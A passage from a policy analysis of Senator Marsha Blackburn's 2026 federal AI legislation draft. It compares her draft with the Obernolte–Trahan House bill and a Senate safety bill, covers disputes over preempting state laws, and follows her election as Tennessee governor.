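Tennessee's music industry helps explain which state laws Blackburn defended. Roll Call noted that protections for artists are especially important to her constituents in Nashville. A freeze threatened the ELVIS Act, and the NO FAKES Act would give singers similar rights nationwide. The week before her April article, she hosted a roundtable with more than 20 creators, and she wrote that AI could cut musicians' incomes by a quarter in the coming years.

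Concern for musicians explains less about the rest of the draft, since songwriters have no special interest in nuclear laboratories testing AI or in quarterly reports on layoffs. Even on digital replicas, Blackburn was willing to limit what states could do in future, as long as existing rights survived.

Blackburn entered the governor's race in August 2025, about a month after the Senate vote. Ambition is a weak explanation for her views on preemption, which she held long before the campaign. In June 2026, five months before the election, she was negotiating to give up some state powers that a candidate concerned only with her next office would have defended. Still, defending state laws is a natural position for a candidate for governor, and naming a bill after Trump is unlikely to have hurt her with Republican primary voters.

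### Supporters who want different things

Blackburn's office published a list of 23 supporters in April. Ten represent writers, musicians, film studios, publishers or other copyright interests, and none is an AI company. Others are child safety groups, conservative organizations and groups worried about dangerous AI. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son died after online bullying, called the draft a potential "game changer" for families. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network praised the draft's federal testing program and its collection of data on loss of control.

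Not everyone on the list endorsed the whole text. The Motion Picture Association said only that it appreciated Blackburn's commitment to intellectual property and responsible innovation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI called the provisions on testing, accountability and jobs "a strong starting point" for negotiation.

The supporters also disagree about state laws. Mike Davis of the Article III Project praised Blackburn for ending the patchwork of state laws. Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also backs her draft, but Carson said in June that the preemption in a rival House bill would be a "generational mistake". Both can support Blackburn because she has promised one rulebook in her announcements but written a draft that keeps state laws. She would risk losing Carson's support if she added broad preemption, but without it Davis would have to accept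 a bill that doesn't end the patchwork.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, rejected the draft. Nathan Leamer, an advocate of AI innovation, mocked it as the "name, image, and likeness" version of the White House framework, according to Mitchell. He had a point about creators' influence on the text, but its requirements for chatbots and powerful models would cost AI companies at least as much as its provisions for creators.

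Republicans in Congress were divided. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana agreed with Blackburn that states should be free to protect children more strictly than federal law does. But Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, who supported the draft, expected House leaders to try to remove its strongest provisions and add broad preemption. Cruz's support mattered most because he chairs the Commerce Committee. Blackburn's office gave him a copy of the draft before releasing it, but Axios reported at the time that his position was unclear.

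### The parts that moved

The draft's size made it hard to pass. Roll Call pointed out in March that several committees could claim jurisdiction over it. A senator who objected only to the copyright rules would have had a reason to block the whole bill, including the chatbot rules. Cochrane thought KOSA and the GUARD Act might pass both chambers if Congress separated them from the rest.

Three components did advance on their own. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act in April and the NO FAKES Act in June. On August 5, the Commerce Committee approved a version of KOSA that Blackburn had rewritten, by voice vote, according to *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. In *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026), she and Senator Blumenthal called the approval "a major victory" for bereaved families.

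The House remained the main obstacle for KOSA. In June it passed its own child safety package, which lacked a duty of care. Blackburn and Blumenthal called the package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026).

Blackburn's package with the White House seemed close to becoming a bill that same month. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that she would introduce it "soon" and that it would also include the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores verify users' ages. One unnamed conservative leader called the package the White House's last chance to win over part of the populist revolt against AI, but had reservations about the preemption.

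The James Madison Institute opposed the trade for a different reason, arguing that the administration would get relief from state AI rules only by accepting child safety and digital replica rules that restrict online speech. It called that a "Pyrrhic victory". The argument is strongest on age checks, which would affect every adult, and weaker on general preemption, where the institute and the White House want much the same thing.

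Cruz, who had wanted a ten-year freeze, became more favorable in July. He said that if Blackburn introduced her child safety bill with narrow preemption, he intended to hold a committee vote and expected to support it, according to NAMIC (2026), an insurance industry association. But four months after releasing her draft, Blackburn still had not introduced the smaller package either.

Blackburn does not appear to have introduced either text or published a revised draft by early December. By late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026). Two days after that report, Cruz blocked her attempt to pass the NO FAKES Act without a recorded vote.

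### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The draft's main rival is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Like Blackburn's, it is a discussion draft, and at 269 pages it is almost as long. Four other House members from both parties, including Houchin, joined the release.

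The House draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. For example, California could not enforce its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, but it could probably keep its safety rules for companion chatbots. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

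In return, the largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain in these plans how they protect unreleased model weights, respond to safety incidents and deal with models that might evade oversight inside the company.

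| | Blackburn's draft | Obernolte–Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers have special duties | Those using more than 10²⁶ training operations | Those building frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take part in federal testing | Publish a risk plan |
| Fine | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |
| State laws on developing AI | Nearly all stay | Overridden for three years |
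| State laws on using AI | Nearly all stay | Stay |

A startup that trained a very large model but had few customers would have to join Blackburn's testing program but would not be subject to the House draft's planning rules. An established company with $1 billion in revenue would have to meet both sets of requirements if both drafts passed.

The House approach closely resembles the frontier AI section that Blackburn included in her December summary but later dropped. A compromise between the two drafts might therefore restore her earlier idea, perhaps with the Energy Department's tests added.

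Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Roll Call noted that the text does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reported that the bill would not override the state laws, but that is hard to reconcile with what Trahan's office said.

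Opposition came quickly. Carson's group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support a ban on state AI laws. Steinhauser praised the draft for addressing loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". By that test, the draft does best on catastrophic risk, where it would replace state duties with similar federal ones. It does worse on training data if it overrides state disclosure laws without a federal equivalent.

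The House draft had political problems too. Axios reported in June that it was unlikely to become the basis for AI policy in this Congress because the White House was in talks with Blackburn. IAPP described the response to the draft as tepid and said it differed from the plans of Representative Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, who was focused on preemption.

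### A Senate safety bill and narrower proposals

In September, attention moved to a third plan, a bipartisan AI safety bill that Senators Klobuchar and Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune, were negotiating, according to LaCasse (2026). The bill would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That last power would go further than Title VI of Blackburn's draft, under which a developer that cooperated with testing could release a model despite a bad result.

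In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described the bill as the most likely route to a law in 2026 but expected a difficult negotiation. Cantwell had already voiced concerns. Each side had something to dislike because the three negotiators had combined strong federal duties with the loss of state laws, the two issues that had divided Congress for more than a year.

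Congress is also considering several narrower bills. The CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and Democratic Senator Brian Schatz, would let parents oversee their children's chatbot use. It would also require companies to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or materially assisting suicide, according to *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The Commerce Committee approved the bill on the same day as KOSA, along with bills on young people's privacy and AI toys.

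### A new governor and a new Congress

Blackburn won the governor's race on November 3 with 45.5% of the vote. Her Democratic opponent, Jerri Green, took 43%, and an independent took 9.3% (Skinner, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*, 2026). Blackburn must resign from the Senate to take office (Associated Press, *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee*, 2026).

If Blackburn resigned from the Senate early, the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, would appoint her successor. She wants to choose her own replacement, according to Rau (2026) in *Sen. Marsha Blackburn could appoint her own replacement in the Senate*. Motycka reported in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement* that she will probably resign moments before her inauguration as governor on January 16, 2027. Her appointee would serve until the November 2028 election.

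Committees have approved KOSA, the GUARD Act and the NO FAKES Act, but all three bills will expire with the 119th Congress on January 3 unless they become law first. The deadline affects Blackburn's draft less directly because it has not been introduced. She could introduce it as late as her last two weeks as a senator, but she would probably leave office before any committee considered it.

Other sponsors of the source bills could continue without her. Hawley's term runs until 2031, and Blumenthal's and Welch's run until 2029. But Durbin, who wrote the product liability bill with Hawley, is retiring, and the Senate safety talks will also lose Klobuchar, one of their main negotiators, who won the Minnesota governor's race. Blackburn's appointee may share her views but would lack her years of work on KOSA and her record of defeating a freeze.

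As governor, Blackburn will be able to sign the kind of state AI laws that her draft would keep but a broader preemption bill might override. If Congress again proposes to block those laws before passing its own protections, she could oppose the proposal for the same reason she gave in 2025.
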